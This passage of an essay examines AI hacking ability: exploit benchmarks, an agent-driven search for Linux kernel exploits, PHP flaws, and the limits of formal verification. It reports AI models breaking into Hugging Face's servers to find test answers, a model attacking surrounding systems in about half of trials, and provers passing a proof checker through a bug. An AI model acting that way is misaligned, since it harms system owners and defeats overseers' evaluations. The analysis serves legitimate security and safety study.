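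Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives better evidence about a defended target. It contains 41 patched flaws in V8 and keeps the sandbox on, although the agent also sees the patch. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any of the flaws under the same conditions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score.

OpenAI worried that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent. Prior knowledge probably explains part of Astra's drop from 100 percent, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. But during the test, Astra used two flaws that nobody had reported.

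### Flaws that nobody had reported

In ExploitGym, somebody has already found the flaw. The argument about superhuman hackers mainly concerns attacks that defenders don't know to expect, so searches for new flaws are more relevant.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the largest such search, in which OpenAI used AI agents to examine the latest Linux kernel in October 2026. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 percent of the kernel. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724. Further agents then attacked machines with the usual defences switched on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control, using 948 different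 flaws.

An attacker would need an account on the machine to use any of these exploits. But these results leave little doubt that AI can find and exploit serious flaws in software that many people have tried to secure. The search cost about $1,280 per exploited flaw, whereas hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

The researchers examined 166 of the exploits and found ten techniques they had never seen before. The techniques were also new to outside experts on attacking the Linux kernel. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can find attacks no defender has imagined, but it is limited because OpenAI has kept the details secret and a new technique may be a small variation on an old one. Help Net Security also reports that 20 of 200 exploits in an early run worked through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent thought it was using. An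 agent can evidently succeed without fully understanding why, which slightly resembles the Q\*bert case.

OpenAI also ran the agents on a version of Google's kernelCTF, a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attack. In 112 hours, they produced 21 exploits that gave complete control, while Google's own programme had accepted 26 from all its participants so far in 2026. The cost per exploit hardly rose:

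- Standard kernel: $1,213,430 / 948 ≈ $1,280
- Hardened kernel: $32,936 / 21 ≈ $1,570

In the fuzzing example, after defenders removed the 40 most common bugs, the number an attacker could expect to find fell from 20 to about one millionth. There was no comparable drop here. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed greatly in size, and spending another $32,936 might not produce another 21 exploits. But the result is evidence against the idea that hardening always puts the remaining flaws out of reach, at least for agents that search by reading code.

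### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In an audit that OpenAI paid for in August, a researcher at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21.

Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains the underlying mistake. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to its cleanup routine, which treats any half-built data as complete. This is a clear case of what Dullien calls a weird state, and an attacker who can arrange the half-built data in advance can steer what PHP does next.

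PHP's maintainers had known about the flaw for two years but had not considered it urgent. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that experts had pointed out this type of bug decades earlier and dismissed it as too hard to exploit. The new contribution was a working attack. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), thought the necessary chain of steps was at the edge of what people could practically achieve.

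Something similar happened in ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview made one V8 exploit work almost every time. The published versions had depended on luck. According to Cheng and colleagues, one of the benchmark's creators had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had rejected it as too complicated. An AI may therefore surprise defenders either by thinking of something new, as one seems to have done in Linux, or by carrying out an attack that experts had thought of but considered impractical. The second kind of surprise could matter just as much, because many judgments that a system is secure depend on attacks being impractical.

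The PHP attack still needed work for each target. In *php2shell*, Hacktron reports giving five models a working exploit and asking them to adapt it to another server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six, while three openly available models failed. The extra work may help explain why Hacktron found no convincing evidence of mass attacks by October 26, even though millions of servers remained vulnerable. Hacktron also suggests the simpler explanation that stolen data is hard to sell and criminals risk prison.

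Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. The developers could fix the flaws in each case, and Linux's maintainers fixed 61 of the exploited Linux flaws within ten days. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports.

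### Targets that still hold out

These discoveries show what AI can find when it can choose among thousands of places to look. A defender checking whether one particular system is safe needs a different test. FrontierCyber, from the security lab Irregular, gives models a goal on a real phone, database, online service or network, with every defence on and no flaw planted. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular rates each challenge beforehand as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, partly by how many people have already searched the target for flaws.

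Irregular also records partial success. For example, a web browser should not be able to tell which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never completes the attack. Only the graders use this signal, and the model gets no running score of the kind that guided the older agents.

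Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the first three difficulty levels and exploited several previously unknown flaws. But most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved an Elite one. These results are consistent with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and separately took control of a hardened operating system. Astra can defeat some well-defended systems, but an attacker can't rely on it to defeat a chosen target.

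### A real intrusion to cheat on a test

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a test they were taking. The models used real exploits to game the test, including some that relied on previously unknown flaws. A single event can therefore involve both reward gaming and bug exploitation.

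The intrusion into Hugging Face required bug-exploitation skills that the CoastRunners boat never needed, but reward gaming explains why the models attacked at all, since nobody had asked them to. Greater hacking skill doesn't necessarily make such attacks more likely. OpenAI later built a test where a model facing the hardest ExploitGym problems could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, did so in roughly half of the trials (OpenAI has published figures of 48 and 56 percent), while Astra, the better hacker, never did.

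### What the older cases still add

Suppose someone wants to know whether AI can find serious flaws in software that experts have worked to secure. The hide-and-seek ramp might once have changed their mind a little, but it should hardly affect anyone who knows about the Linux results. If R stands for those results, the ramp matters only as far as this ratio differs from 1:

P(ramp goes through the wall | superhuman hackers are possible, R) / P(ramp goes through the wall | they are not possible, R)

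A rough physics simulator will have gaps in either case, and R already includes all the evidence the ramp gave about flaws in real systems, so the ratio must be very close to 1.

Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about security, so some of their success may come from applying known methods quickly and patiently. The older agents learned without any human writing, and the ones playing hide-and-seek still found tricks that nobody had shown them. This gives the older agents one advantage as evidence about whether AI could go beyond what people know. But the ten new Linux techniques are better evidence even on that point, because experts had spent years looking for ways to attack the kernel, while nobody had been looking for ways to remove ramps from the arena.

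The older cases help more in understanding where flaws come from. The ramp got out because of faulty code, while the boat went in circles because of a badly chosen reward. Coding errors are still so common in software like Linux or PHP that an attacker hardly needs any other kind of mistake. Attackers would need other kinds if programmers could eliminate coding errors.

### Software with a proof

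Some programmers try to eliminate coding errors with formal verification. They write a specification S, which is a precise statement of what a program should do, and a list of assumptions A about everything the program depends on. They then prove a theorem of this form, usually with a proof checker, software that confirms every step:

if A is true, then for every possible input, what the program does satisfies S

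The theorem covers every input, including those a fuzzer never tries, so if the proof is sound, even an unlimited search will not find an exception. This is an obstacle to the argument about superhuman hackers, which depends on the assumption that a strong enough search can find flaws in any system.

Evidence that such proofs work comes from a study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah describe a tool they wrote to generate random but valid programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler responsible had probably made a wrong-code error, meaning it had silently produced a program that does the wrong thing. Over three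 years, the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has been proved to preserve the behavior of the programs it translates. The wrong-code errors that the group found in CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover at the time. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in the verified part, although the same method had found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Random programs are far from the strongest possible attack, but the proof gives a reason to expect that the verified part would also withstand a stronger one.

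CompCert's theorem assumed a description of one type of processor that left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, because the developers relied on a later program to reject numbers that were too large. CompCert produced some instructions that broke the limit, and the later program rejected them. If it had accepted them, the translated program could have run incorrectly, even though the theorem would still have been true.

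### Where verified systems fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems whose job is to keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16, but none in the verified methods by which the computers reach agreement:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to networks and files | 11 |
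| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

One of the systems, Verdi, used spaces and line breaks to separate the commands that users sent. The unverified code did not check whether a user's text contained these characters, so a user could hide an extra command inside data. The verified part then carried out the command correctly. Web applications have had the same type of flaw for decades, and an attacker would need no new kind of skill to find it in Verdi.

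Only some of the flaws left after verification are therefore mismatches between the specification and what the designers intended. In this study, three of the 16 were. Most of the rest were ordinary bugs in the unverified code around the verified part, and an AI that can search the Linux kernel should be good at finding those. Verification can still help a great deal, because it leaves the attacker much less code to search.

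Programmers could also verify the connecting code. The more they verify, the more the specification matters, because a proof can't show that S was the right thing to prove. Lehman and colleagues recount another experiment that illustrates this, an old case of reward gaming in which the repair program GenProg had to fix a program for sorting lists. The tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

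A proof would not have helped, because the empty list satisfies the same incomplete requirement for every input:

for every i, item i of the output ≤ item i + 1 of the output

The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. The omission is obvious once someone points it out, but a real specification may run to thousands of lines.

The Graylog flaw, which let ordinary users create access tokens for other people's accounts, shows how software could have a valid security proof and still be insecure. If Graylog's developers had proved that only users with permission to create tokens can create one, the theorem would have been true of the faulty software, but an ordinary user could still have obtained an administrator's powers. Yudkowsky's password program has the same weakness, since its proof covers its answers but not how long it takes to give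 them.

An attacker facing such a system has to find behaviour that satisfies S but not what the designers wanted. The CoastRunners agent did much the same with its reward. If coding errors become rare, finding loopholes will make up a larger share of hacking, and it will be more plausible that reward gaming and bug exploitation show the same ability.

The similarity has limits, because an attacker has to work out what the designers wanted, which the boat never did. Language models may be well suited to this because they can read a specification, but the models tested on business-logic flaws often failed at it. ExploitGym and the searches of Linux and PHP can't show whether newer models do better, because that work involved unverified software and mostly coding errors.

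### Fooling a proof checker

AI systems that write proofs show the whole problem on a small scale. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof. Such a system can earn its reward without proving what its designers wanted, either by exploiting a bug or by taking advantage of a flaw in how the reward was specified.

The first is to prove a theorem that somebody stated wrongly. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone asks for a natural number x such that x − 5 = 0 and x is not 5. No such number exists in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean x = 3 is a correct answer. This is reward gaming because the checker worked correctly and the fault is in the question.

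The second is to get the checker to accept something that isn't a proof. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the smaller of its two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models had solved 13 problems that the larger one had not, all from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The extra proofs turned out to depend on a bug in Lean, which failed to report an error when a proof was incomplete. This is bug exploitation, and the bug was in the software around Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were also outside the carefully built part of the software.

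A skilled hacker might have found the same bug on purpose, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek's model understood it. If an incomplete proof was accepted during training, it would have earned the same reward as a complete one, and the model would have learned to write more proofs like it. In that respect, the model is more like the Q\*bert network than like the agents that read the Linux kernel.

Developers can guard against a faulty proof checker by running each proof through a second, independently written one, since the two are unlikely to share a bug. A second checker cannot catch a badly stated theorem, because every correct checker will accept a valid proof of it. Similarly, better tools can keep reducing coding errors and faulty proofs in verified software, but someone still has to compare the specification with what people want. If an AI writes the software and is rewarded when the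 proof passes, it may satisfy a careless specification as literally as GenProg did, leaving a loophole for attackers to find.
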